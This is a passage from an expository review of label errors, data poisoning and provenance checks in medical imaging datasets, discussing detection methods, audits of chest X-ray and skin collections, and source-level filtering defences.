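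Ranked review can also improve a test set. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two models on photographs in which 40% of the test labels were wrong. The better model was 69.9% accurate on the true labels and the worse one 65.8%, but on the flawed test labels the worse model scored higher, at 46.5% to 45.9%. Relabelling the most suspicious 10% of the test images made their scores almost equal, and relabelling 20% gave the better model the higher score. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before putting any remaining effort into the training set.

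### Comparing a film with its neighbours

*Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfClean, which first trains a network by self-supervision. This stage uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. In the main version, one network learns to match another's output for different views of the same image. Images that look alike should then have similar representations, whatever their labels.

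For each image, SelfClean measures the distance a to the nearest image with the same label and the distance b to the nearest image with a different label. The score is

b²/(a² + b²),

and a low score is suspicious. If a film labelled "no finding" is 0.2 from the nearest film with that label and 0.1 from the nearest pneumothorax film, its score is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Swapping the distances gives 0.8.

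Using only the nearest images hides the error when two almost identical films of one patient have the same wrong label. The distance a between them is close to zero, so both scores are close to 1 and both labels look correct. An auditor should therefore look for near-duplicates before ranking the labels.

Gröger and colleagues tested SelfClean and confident learning by changing 5% of the labels in two medical collections, one of X-rays labelled by body part and one of photographs of skin disease. They either chose the wrong labels with equal probability or favoured common labels. The last row of the table comes from a later test on real errors, described below.

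| Images and wrong labels | Share wrong | Confident learning, AUROC | SelfClean, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X-rays by body part, equal probability | 5% | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| X-rays by body part, common labels favoured | 5% | 0.968 | 0.990 |
| Skin disease, equal probability | 5% | 0.679 | 0.714 |
| Skin disease, common labels favoured | 5% | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Skin disease, real errors | 32% | 0.481 | 0.583 |

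Both methods did very well at finding wrong body-part labels on X-rays, where an error might be a chest labelled as an abdomen. They did much worse on skin disease, where different diagnoses can look alike, and neither was consistently better at finding the errors planted in the skin labels. Chest radiographs labelled by diagnosis are probably closer in difficulty to the skin photographs, so the body-part results are a poor guide to how either method would perform on those radiographs.

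### Real errors

The test in the last row comes from Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*. They asked medically knowledgeable online workers to check the labels on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin diseases and flag a label only if it was clearly wrong. A statistical model combined the workers' votes and classified 5,346 labels as wrong.

Confident learning did no better than chance, and SelfClean did only slightly better. Of the 100 images each method ranked as most suspicious, at most 35 were mislabelled, compared with about 32 in a random 100, so reviewing images in ranked order would have saved these auditors almost no work.

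The verdicts used to score the methods are uncertain too. Three dermatologists checked 400 of them, and their majority agreed with the workers on 67%. That sample deliberately covered the range from clear to doubtful cases, so agreement across the full collection may be higher. Errors in the verdicts would lower a good detector's score, and the disagreement shows how hard it is to tell which labels are wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 didn't match the ones people recognised.

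Experts had more success in a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* reports that, when they re-read images on which a model disagreed with the human label, they overturned 64% of the labels that indicated disease (560 of 880) but only 5% of those that indicated none (140 of 2,710). Reading the 880 first would have found 80% of these errors with a quarter of the readings. A hospital could run a small pilot to learn which kind of disagreement to check first.

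The study doesn't show how many errors remained among images whose labels matched the model's predictions. Comparing the two would not reveal an error that appeared in both.

Developers can also leave the errors in place and use a training method designed to tolerate them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten such methods on seven medical datasets and found that performance fell substantially when there were many wrong labels or the errors followed real-world patterns.

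### Random and targeted flips

An attacker who flips labels at random produces errors much like the planted ones in these tests. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this from an adversarial attack, in which the attacker selects the examples that do the most damage. An adversarial attack requires knowledge of the model and its training, and for neural networks the best choice of labels to flip isn't clear. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes early experiments on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which carefully chosen flips did damage even when the training method was designed to resist errors. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) developed an optimised attack and a defence that relabels suspicious examples in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*.

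None of this work used radiographs, and nobody seems to have compared random and targeted flips on them. The difference could be large, judging by a simple calculation. Suppose 200 radiographs show a pneumothorax, 50 of them from a portable machine, and an attacker changes 40 of the 200 labels to "no finding". Suppose also that the network can distinguish the portable machine's radiographs from the rest, and that the probability it gives each label matches that label's share among similar radiographs.

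| Films the attacker chooses from | Share flipped | Loss for a correct label | Loss for a flipped label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 200 pneumothorax films | 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| The portable machine's 50 | 80% | 1.61 | 0.22 |

When the flips are random, the wrong labels have the higher loss, so experts would read those films first. When the attacker targets the portable machine, the ten portable films whose labels are still correct have the higher loss, and the 40 flipped ones look normal. Experts would then read the correctly labelled films first, and an auditor who deleted the suspicious films would leave only mislabelled portable films in the training data.

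Confident learning has the same problem, because the pattern appears in all four parts of the dataset. SelfClean builds its representation without labels but uses them to compare neighbours. A flipped portable film will often have another flipped portable film close by, which makes its label look correct.

In the closest experimental comparison, Bernhardt and colleagues used photographs with 40% wrong labels. Of the images their ranking selected, 97.5% were mislabelled when the errors were random, and 86.8% when the errors depended on the image's appearance. The drop is modest, but the appearance-dependent errors did not affect a whole group of images, whereas the targeted flips in the example do.

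In at least one experiment on deliberate label flipping in chest radiographs, a classifier trained on features from explanation maps distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86. This method could alert an auditor to a suspect model, but it would not identify the flipped radiographs. It also requires examples of both poisoned and clean models, and a classifier trained on one pattern of flips might not detect another.

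### Errors made by labelling software

Labelling software that misreads one hospital's reports can produce the same pattern as a targeted attack. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that networks can learn to reproduce a dataset's mistakes instead of recognising disease. The wrong labels then have a low loss and look like clean data.

The clearest evidence for this comes from outside medicine. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 document images, many of which were mislabelled in the same way because nobody had defined the categories precisely. Confident learning assigned high confidence to the wrong labels because the network had learned the mistaken convention. The audit concluded that measuring the error rate required human review.

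Medical labels can be just as one-sided. For enlarged cardiomediastinum in MIMIC-CXR, the radiologist disagreed with most of the software's mentions. Bernhardt and colleagues tested a less extreme case by raising the share of wrong labels in their radiographs to 20%, at which point 43% of the labels indicating an opacity were wrong. Co-teaching lost most of its advantage over ordinary training, but combining it with self-supervision still helped.

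Random checks can find errors that a ranking misses. In the example of the portable machine, suppose there are also 800 normal films, 100 of them from that machine. After the attack, 840 films have the label "no finding", and 40 of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If the auditor samples each machine separately, ten "no finding" films from the portable machine would give a similar chance, because 40 of its 140 are wrong. An auditor could therefore choose some films at random from each hospital and machine, and take the rest from the ranked list.

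### Re-reading or deleting atypical cases

All three kinds of method can mistake an unusual film for a mislabelled one. Confident learning and loss-based ranking flag films that the network diagnoses badly, and SelfClean flags films whose closest neighbours have a different diagnosis. Bernhardt and colleagues show a correctly labelled radiograph that their method flagged because the network confused lung nodules with pneumonia opacities.

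People make mistakes on unusual images too. In the retinopathy study, severe short-sightedness was the most common reason for wrongly labelling a healthy image as diseased, accounting for 28.5% of these errors. Atypical images are therefore worth re-reading, but their labels aren't necessarily wrong.

Deleting flagged images can be harmless on average. Northcutt and colleagues removed about 10% of ImageNet's training images this way, and accuracy rose slightly. Gröger and colleagues deleted the images SelfClean had flagged in the training sets of three skin collections, and typical scores changed by less than one percentage point in either direction. They still advise against treating a flag as a reason to delete an image, since it may show a rare disease.

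An average can hide that loss. Suppose a collection has 40 films labelled with a rare disease, four of them wrongly, and a detector flags those four along with eight correctly labelled but atypical films. Deleting all 12 would remove 8 of the 36 genuine cases, or 22%, and leave the model with fewer examples of the forms that are already hardest for it to classify. If the auditor also deleted similar films from the test set, this weakness would be harder to notice. Three radiologists could instead re-read the 12 films in a little over an hour of combined time, correct the four labels and keep every image.

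## What audits of real imaging collections have found

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the faults themselves and knew how many to look for. An audit instead examines a collection as people download it. Audits matter for poison detection because accidental faults can hide poison, and because clean images can form the kind of group that a detector flags.

### Labels on chest radiographs

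ChestX-ray14 is an enlarged version of ChestX-ray8, with 112,120 frontal chest films of 30,805 patients at one US research hospital. Software extracted its labels from the written reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) re-read 50 random films for each label, checking only whether each film showed the labelled finding. He used a lenient rule that accepted any plausible sign and a stricter one closer to clinical practice.

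The table shows the percentage of labels he judged correct, next to the figures from the dataset makers' own check.

| Label | Lenient rule | Stricter rule | Makers' check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
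| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |

The makers had checked their software against reports from a different collection, which measured how well it extracted findings from text. Oakden-Rayner attributes much of the gap to the reports, which don't list everything visible on a film. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the previous film. If Oakden-Rayner is right, even software that interpreted every report perfectly would produce wrong labels.

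His percentages are rough, since they depend on one reader and 50 films per label. If he reports 70%, the true figure could easily be 55% or 80%. He also didn't measure how often the software missed a finding, although he noticed many films with an unlabelled hernia.

The emphysema labels failed because the software confused pulmonary emphysema, a lung disease, with subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. 86% of the films labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin. If activation clustering separated the two conditions, it would treat the smaller cluster as suspect, but that cluster would hold the correctly labelled films. An auditor who deleted it would keep almost only mislabelled films.

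Labels that radiologists assign directly can also be unreliable. Without seeing the original labels, Oakden-Rayner re-read 714 studies from MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays that Stanford radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. The Stanford radiologists had marked as abnormal 80% of the studies he considered abnormal and 25% of those he considered normal. Agreement was worst for worn joints, only 60% of which they had marked as abnormal, perhaps because MURA's documentation doesn't define "abnormal".

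Radiologists later relabelled part of ChestX-ray14 for a pneumonia competition. In the competition films that Bernhardt and colleagues used, the radiologists' labels differed from the software's about 8% of the time. This rate is much lower than Oakden-Rayner's error rates, partly because it includes films that both labelled as having no opacity.

The 2025 review *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* still lists negation ("no evidence of pneumonia") and uncertainty ("cannot exclude effusion") as weak points of the rule-based software used to label CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate label, while ChestX-ray14 often forces such findings into yes or no. A developer who pools the two could therefore get different labels for equally doubtful films, depending on which hospital they came from.

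### Duplicates and leaks in skin collections

Label errors are harder to find when a collection contains the same image several times. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) audited the popular skin collections HAM10000, DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k. HAM10000 has 10,015 magnified photographs from clinics in Australia and Austria, and DermaMNIST contains the same photographs reduced to 28 by 28 pixels.

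The 10,015 photographs in DermaMNIST show 7,470 lesions, because 1,956 lesions appear more than once, from different angles or at different magnifications. The dataset's makers split the photographs into training, validation and test sets without keeping each lesion's photographs together. As a result, the training and test sets share 641 lesions, which account for 886 images. DermaMNIST comes without file names, so the auditors had to ask its makers which image was which to confirm this.

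HAM10000's own records had errors too. Abhishek and colleagues used software to compare every pair of photographs, then examined the 1,000 most similar pairs. They found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion but were recorded as showing different lesions.

Leakage usually inflates test results, because a model can recognise a lesion it saw in training. But when the auditors moved the shared lesions into the training set, one network's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.5%. The move also enlarged the training set and left a smaller, different test set, so the rise doesn't show that the leak was harmless. The same type of network was only 67.6% accurate on 1,511 separate test images.

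Repeated images also weaken confident learning. If a network has trained on another photograph of the same lesion with the same wrong label, it may repeat the error, so the wrong label will look correct.

The third collection, Fitzpatrick17k, holds the 16,577 skin photographs that online workers checked for *CleanPatrick*. The photographs come from two online atlases, and no biopsies confirmed their labels. The software flagged 1,425 pairs as nearly identical, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 1,419 of the 1,425 pairs. Some photographs appeared up to ten times. The collection also contained pictures of plants and animals.

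In 93 of the 1,425 duplicate pairs, the two photographs had different diagnoses. Unless the diagnoses overlap, at least one label in each of those 93 pairs must be wrong, and an auditor can see this without a reference standard. A looser similarity threshold gave 2,498 conflicting pairs, but the auditors didn't confirm by hand that all of them were duplicates.

Estimates of Fitzpatrick17k's overall error rate vary widely. Two dermatologists checked 504 photographs for the dataset's creators and found 3.4% mislabelled, while *CleanPatrick* estimated that 32% of the labels were wrong. Ambiguous photographs may explain much of the difference, since the dermatologists considered only 69% of their sample clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease.

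Chest collections have a related problem with repeated patients. In ChestX-ray14, 18 patients have more than 100 films each, 2,310 in total. Many of the collection's repeat films probably come from daily X-rays in intensive care, which change little from day to day. Only 227 films in the collection are labelled "hernia", so the films of one such patient could form a compact group in a rare class.

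### Copies that lose their history

Sharing sites are another source of duplicates. *Copycats*, by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, examined how people share the ten most cited medical imaging datasets and twenty datasets from other fields. Besides the hundreds of copies of skin photographs described earlier, it found 350 datasets on Kaggle related to BraTS, a brain tumour collection, and 24 related to INBreast, a set of mammograms. One uploader described a copy of INBreast as a backup.

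Some copies contained the wrong images. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, apparently because a heart collection and a lung collection share the initials ACDC. A copy of one skin collection included photographs from another. Such images could easily form their own group in a network's activations, so a detector might flag them even though nobody intended harm.

Users often can't tell from the documentation where an image came from. Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, and a dataset can score 100% even if its owner never plans to update it. Owners can describe the origin of their data as vaguely as "uses internet sources". Even among the ten original medical datasets, only six clearly identified which images belonged to which patient. To check this for a copy, a user may have to download the whole dataset.

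*Copycats* examined copies and their documentation, so it can't show how many copies have altered labels or pixels. In 2025, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues followed it with a living review, *In the Picture*, which links 16 datasets to 24 later findings about them. A user who knows which original collection a copy came from could use the review to learn of errors that others have already found.

### COVID-19 collections

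Early in the pandemic, researchers built datasets quickly by taking COVID-19 images from one source and other images from elsewhere. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers on models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest images. They found 2,212 papers, reviewed 61 in detail, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

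Of the 61 papers, 32 used public data. Anyone could contribute images to some of these collections, so users couldn't know whether the patients had COVID-19. Roberts and colleagues treat open contribution as a source of bias, but it would also have let an attacker submit poisoned images. In one paper, the researchers tested their model on data they believed was external, but it included both of their training datasets.

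According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, the films without COVID-19 used for most published models came from a Kaggle collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A network could tell these from films of adults with COVID-19 by ribcage size. The children's films appear to come from the same hospital as the X-rays in Tamang's poisoning experiments.

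*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays had learned shortcuts. The researchers examined several models that others had proposed, according to a 2021 summary by the University of Washington's Allen School, where they worked. They used maps of the pixels that influenced the models' predictions and a second network that generates altered images. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes their finding that, for most films, the models relied on regions outside the lungs.

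That 2021 paper compared 655 films of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 films of other pneumonias taken before the disease emerged. The older films can't be missed cases of COVID-19, so their labels are more certain. But because every comparison film is older, any change in equipment or image processing could reveal the label.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering would both miss a shortcut like this if all the COVID-19 films came from one source and all the other films came from another, because the source would shift each class as a whole and leave no separate group inside it. A separate group appears only when a class mixes several sources, as classes in pooled hospital data usually do.

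### Does clean hospital data form separate groups?

The strongest evidence comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a model to identify which of three US hospital systems a chest film came from, using 158,323 films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the source of ChestX-ray14), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The model correctly identified the source of 99.95% of unseen films from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.59% from Indiana.

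The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were especially useful for identifying the hospital, so a clean network can pick up the kind of mark that served as the trigger in *BadToken*. Cropping out the markers wouldn't solve the problem, because other parts of the image also identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

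Images can differ just as clearly within one hospital. A second network correctly identified whether each of Mount Sinai's 6,254 portable test films was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

A network trained to identify hospitals will learn the differences between them, but poison detectors use a network trained to diagnose disease, which might not. Zech and colleagues tested when such a network would use these differences by changing how common pneumonia was at two of the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The AUROC here measures how well the network separates films with pneumonia from films without it.

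| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals reported the disease at equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates diverged, it did better on films from the training hospitals and worse elsewhere, as one would expect if it was using the hospital to predict the disease. Clean data is therefore most likely to split by hospital when the hospitals report the disease at different rates.

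In the real data, 34.2% of films from Mount Sinai were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% from the NIH. Ranking films by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues also examined the directions in which the network's activations varied most, which is close to what spectral signatures measure. The hospital accounted for more of this variation than pneumonia did. This nearly answers the question, but their analysis covered all films together, not one class at a time. They also don't make clear whether the activations came from the network trained on pneumonia or the one trained to identify hospitals. They did not run a poison detector on the films, as they had no reason to.

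### What a detector would flag

The published counts show how large the hospital groups would be if a developer pooled the Mount Sinai and NIH films.

| Class | Mount Sinai | NIH | Smaller hospital's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 | 8.5% |
| No pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 | 20.1% |

If clustering split each class by hospital, the smaller groups would be the NIH films with pneumonia and the Mount Sinai films without it. Both groups fall below Tamang's 35% limit for a suspicious cluster, so every film in them would be flagged. Deleting those films would leave a dataset in which the hospital predicts the label perfectly.

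Spectral signatures could fail on the same data, as in the earlier calculation with a hospital subgroup. If poison made up 1% of the pneumonia class, it would account for more variance than the difference between the hospitals only if it shifted the activations nearly three times as far. This assumes that the two shifts are perpendicular and the groups are otherwise equally spread out.

Running the detector on each hospital's films separately would remove this split, but films from one hospital could still split by department. Judging by the published rates, the emergency department supplied only about 6% of Mount Sinai's portable films with pneumonia, which is about the size of a poisoned group in many experiments. An auditor would need to know the department and the machine as well as the hospital, and copies on sharing sites often omit these details.

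Treatment can also create a distinct group of images within a label. Oakden-Rayner found that 80% of the films labelled "pneumothorax" showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In many of these films, the lung no longer looked collapsed. He didn't test whether networks recognise the drains, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite studies in which drains affected how models classified pneumothorax.

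If the pneumothorax class split into films with and without a chest drain, the films without one would be the smaller group. Only 60% of those films had correct labels, compared with 90% of the whole class, so they would be worth re-reading, although the 60% is based on only about ten films. The correctly labelled ones include patients with untreated pneumothorax, whom a diagnostic model could help most. An auditor who deleted the whole group would remove those patients from the training data.

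### Has anyone confirmed a malicious case?

None of these audits reports a confirmed case of malicious poisoning in a clinical imaging dataset. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because a hospital or company that discovered one might handle it privately without publishing it.

The auditors were also unlikely to recognise an attack, because they were looking for other faults. Suppose an attacker had put false labels on 5% of the films in ChestX-ray14's pneumonia class. Oakden-Rayner's sample of 50 would probably have included two or three of them. But he judged 20 of the 50 labels wrong even under his lenient rule, and he would have had no reason to separate the attacker's false labels from the software's errors. In a clean-label attack, he would have agreed with the labels on the poisoned films.

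Searching for duplicates could reveal some attacks. If an attacker copied an image, added a trigger and changed the label, and the original was still in the collection, the two would appear as a near-identical pair with conflicting diagnoses. The 93 conflicting pairs in Fitzpatrick17k would be worth checking for triggers. However, Abhishek and colleagues attribute duplicates in the collection to ordinary differences in cropping, lighting and resolution, and a conflicting label can also be an honest mistake.

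Even large differences can go unnoticed until someone looks at the images. Mount Sinai's archive stored the emergency department's portable films with black and white reversed, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they reviewed the images by hand, after their network had learned to tell the departments apart. A faint trigger added to a few dozen films would be much easier to miss.

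## Tracing images to their source: records, source-level tests and rules

Adding a trigger to a radiograph changes the file, even if the trigger is too faint to see. Anyone with a record of the earlier file can detect the change without knowing what the trigger looks like or how clean images vary. Records also show which hospital and machine each image came from, so an auditor can test each source separately.

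### What a DICOM file records

Every DICOM image carries three identifying numbers, one for the patient's study, one for the series of images within it and one for the image. Other fields can give the hospital's name, the scanner's manufacturer, model, serial number and software version, and the time of the exposure. One field marks the pixels as original or derived from another image.

Anyone with suitable software can edit these fields, and de-identification removes many of them. The DICOM standard's basic de-identification profile replaces the three identifying numbers and removes the hospital's name and the scanner's serial number. The standard also has options for keeping the scanner's identity, the dates or the original numbers when the risk to patients is low enough.

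A hospital that doesn't want to name its scanners can label them "machine 1", "machine 2" and so on, and keep the key private. Outsiders can then group films by machine, which would help them tell a scanner's effect from a trigger.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single pixel changes about half the hash's bits. No one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-CXR, publishes SHA-256 hashes with its datasets, so users can check that a download is an exact copy.

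Hashes kept next to the files give little protection against someone who controls the site hosting them and can replace both. A signed manifest is safer. The hospital lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and any later edit to the list makes the check fail. The manifest also needs to include the labels, because a label-flipping attack leaves every image hash unchanged.

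DICOM supports digital signatures stored inside the image file. The scanner can sign an image on creating it, and a technician or doctor can sign to approve it. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* why early signing matters. In an authorised hospital test, they intercepted CT scans travelling between the scanner and the archive. Signing in the archive would have been too late, because the signature would have been computed from the altered scan. A signature made at the scanner would have exposed any change to the signed pixels.

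These signatures rarely help users of public datasets, because de-identification changes signed fields, which invalidates the signatures. The basic profile removes the signatures. To restore the protection, the hospital would have to check the original signature, de-identify the file and sign the new version.

A valid signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, and the file may already have been poisoned or mislabelled by then. A scanner would sign an image reconstructed from Yang and colleagues' altered measurements like any other image. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an even harder case, in which an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to attend real appointments and give scripted medical histories. The records would be authentic and unaltered but contain false information. This scenario concerns written records, has no precedent, and has the paper's lowest confidence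 rating.

### One altered film

Suppose a hospital exports a film labelled "pneumothorax" and signs a manifest listing the film's hash and label. Someone then downloads the film, pastes a bright square into the corner, changes the label to "no finding" and uploads the result under a new name.

If a file's hash doesn't match any entry in the manifest, the auditor knows the file isn't an exact copy of a released one. But the hash doesn't show which film the image came from, because changing one pixel changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole image would.

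A perceptual hash can find the original, because similar images get similar hashes. One simple version shrinks the image to a grid nine cells wide and eight high, then records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour to the right. This gives eight comparisons per row and 64 bits in total.

If the film is 2,700 by 2,400 pixels, each cell covers 300 by 300 pixels. A white square of 60 by 60 pixels fills 4% of the corner cell. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, it raises that cell's average from 40 to about 49. If the neighbouring cell's average is 45, the corner cell changes from the darker of the two to the brighter, and one bit changes. No other bit can change, because the corner cell has only one neighbour in its row. The altered film therefore matches the original on 63 of 64 bits.

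The auditor can now subtract one film from the other to isolate the square, and look up the original label. The table shows what each check would find after different changes. A "pixel hash" is a hash of the pixels without the file header.

| What happened | File hash | Pixel hash | Signed label | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square pasted in after signing | Differs | Differs | Matches | Nearly matches |
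| Label changed after signing | Matches | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| Header edited after signing | Differs | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Honest conversion to JPEG | Differs | Differs | Matches | Nearly matches |
| Square or wrong label added before signing | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches |

The first and fourth rows look the same, which is a problem for collections such as MIMIC-CXR-JPG, whose makers converted every image. Subtraction would still reveal a bright square, but compression errors could hide a faint trigger. A better check is to convert the original again with the same software and settings. If the software is deterministic, the new file should match the released one exactly.

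Perceptual hashes also produce false matches, since most chest films have a similar layout. A collection of 100,000 films contains about 5 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million matched, the auditor would get about 5,000 false matches. A finer comparison could rule out most of them, but someone would still have to look at the rest.

### Testing one source at a time

Provenance can also help when nobody recorded the original hashes. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM, some of whom later developed activation clustering, proposed a four-step filter that evaluates each source as a whole.

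1. Group the untrusted data by source, such as the device that recorded it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without one group.
3. Compare the two models on trusted data.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group. Then test the next one.

An earlier approach tested individual examples. Testing whole groups makes the effect of the poison easier to see and requires far less training. For 10,000 films from five hospitals, the auditor would test five groups instead of each film.

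The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources and can't falsify the record of which source each example came from. It also assumes that the attacker wants to make the model less accurate overall.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on simulated devices, with simple classifiers and no medical images. In one experiment, two of the twelve devices supplied 200 poisoned examples and the other ten supplied clean ones. The poisoning reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it was close to perfect.

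The next table gives accuracy (%) for five of the settings tested, which differ in the number of dishonest devices and the amount of data from each.

| Examples per device | Dishonest devices | No defence | Filter by source | Filter by example | All poison removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2 | 73.0 | 50.6 | 92.6 |
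| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 50% | 50.0 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 92.6 |

In the second row, the filter did worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that false alarms are harmful when each source supplies a lot of data, because the filter discards everything from a flagged source. This is a serious concern for hospitals, which may each supply thousands of films.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, the same group tried to reduce false alarms. They measured how much accuracy changed when they left out groups of trusted data, then removed an untrusted source only if leaving it out improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted examples, this filter improved accuracy even when 70% of the data was poisoned.

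All these results depend on trusted data, which hospitals may struggle to supply. *SAGE* (2026) describes a newer defence that compares suspect data with verified examples without assuming that all of those examples are clean.

The IBM group also designed a version that needs no trusted data. It splits each source's data between a training set and an evaluation set. When it tests a source, it leaves that source out of both sets, so that poisoned data can't distort the test of its own source. In a small simulation, removing the poison from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. When the poison stayed in the evaluation set, removing it from training seemed to lower accuracy to 78%, so the poisoned source looked clean.

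Two dishonest sources can still protect each other. In another simulation, source A shifted the model's boundary between two classes, and source B supplied false examples that were correct only under the shifted boundary. Leaving out A made the model get B's examples wrong, which lowered accuracy from 89% to 78% and made A look honest. The proposed remedy is to retest every source whenever the filter catches one, which takes longer but would expose A once B was gone. Without trusted data, the method stopped helping when 25% of the data was poisoned.

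### Five hospitals

In an invented example, five hospitals each supply 2,000 chest films. Hospital C's films contain a backdoor, and someone has flipped labels at hospital D. Hospital E is honest but treats children, while the others treat adults. The auditor trains one model on all the films and five more that each leave out one hospital. The table compares the six models' accuracy on two possible trusted sets of 400 films.

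| Hospital left out | Trusted films all from A | Trusted films from all five |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| A | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| B | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| C (backdoor) | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| D (flipped labels) | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| E (children) | 87.5% | 79.0% |

Suppose the auditor removes any hospital whose absence raises accuracy by more than one point. If the trusted films all come from A, the filter removes both D and E. It removes E because the children's films make the model slightly worse at diagnosing adults, and the trusted set has no children's films on which to measure their benefit. If the trusted films come from all five hospitals, the filter removes only D.

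It misses C in both cases. C's backdoor doesn't affect films without the trigger, so leaving C out only takes some useful data away from the model. To detect C's backdoor, the auditor could apply exclusionary reclassification, the rule from activation clustering, to each hospital as a whole. This could find triggered films with false labels, but it would probably also flag many of the children's films.

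The two-point gain from removing D could also be due to chance, since it is only eight films out of 400. If the two models disagree on 20 films, the model without D is right on 14 and the full model on 6. Tossing a coin for each of the 20 films would typically produce a difference of four or five, so a difference of eight is suspicious but far from conclusive.

The follow-up's threshold of one standard deviation would be too low here. If the changes follow a bell curve, an honest hospital exceeds it about 16% of the time. With five honest hospitals, judged independently, the filter has a 58% chance of removing at least one, and with it a fifth of the data.

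### When an honest hospital looks poisoned

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, ran much the same comparison on real chest films without an attacker. They treated each of four public collections as one hospital and trained models for nine labels. For each of 108 combinations, they compared a model trained on one hospital's films with a model trained on films from that hospital and a second. They split the films into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and judged each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

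Adding the second hospital made this figure worse in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%). With the total number of training films held constant, it got worse in 51%. An auditor who used this figure to decide whether to exclude a hospital would therefore have rejected honest data about half the time. Average accuracy, which Baracaldo and colleagues used, might have given fewer false alarms.

The trusted set that solved the problem in the invented example wouldn't have prevented these false alarms, because the test films came from both hospitals. Compton and colleagues attribute most of the harm to a shortcut, in which the model guesses the diagnosis from the hospital. Pneumothorax, for instance, appeared on 9.25% of CheXpert's films but 0.31% of those in PadChest, a Spanish collection. In 37 of the 47 harmful combinations, accuracy rose for films whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from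 the hospital alone and fell for the others.

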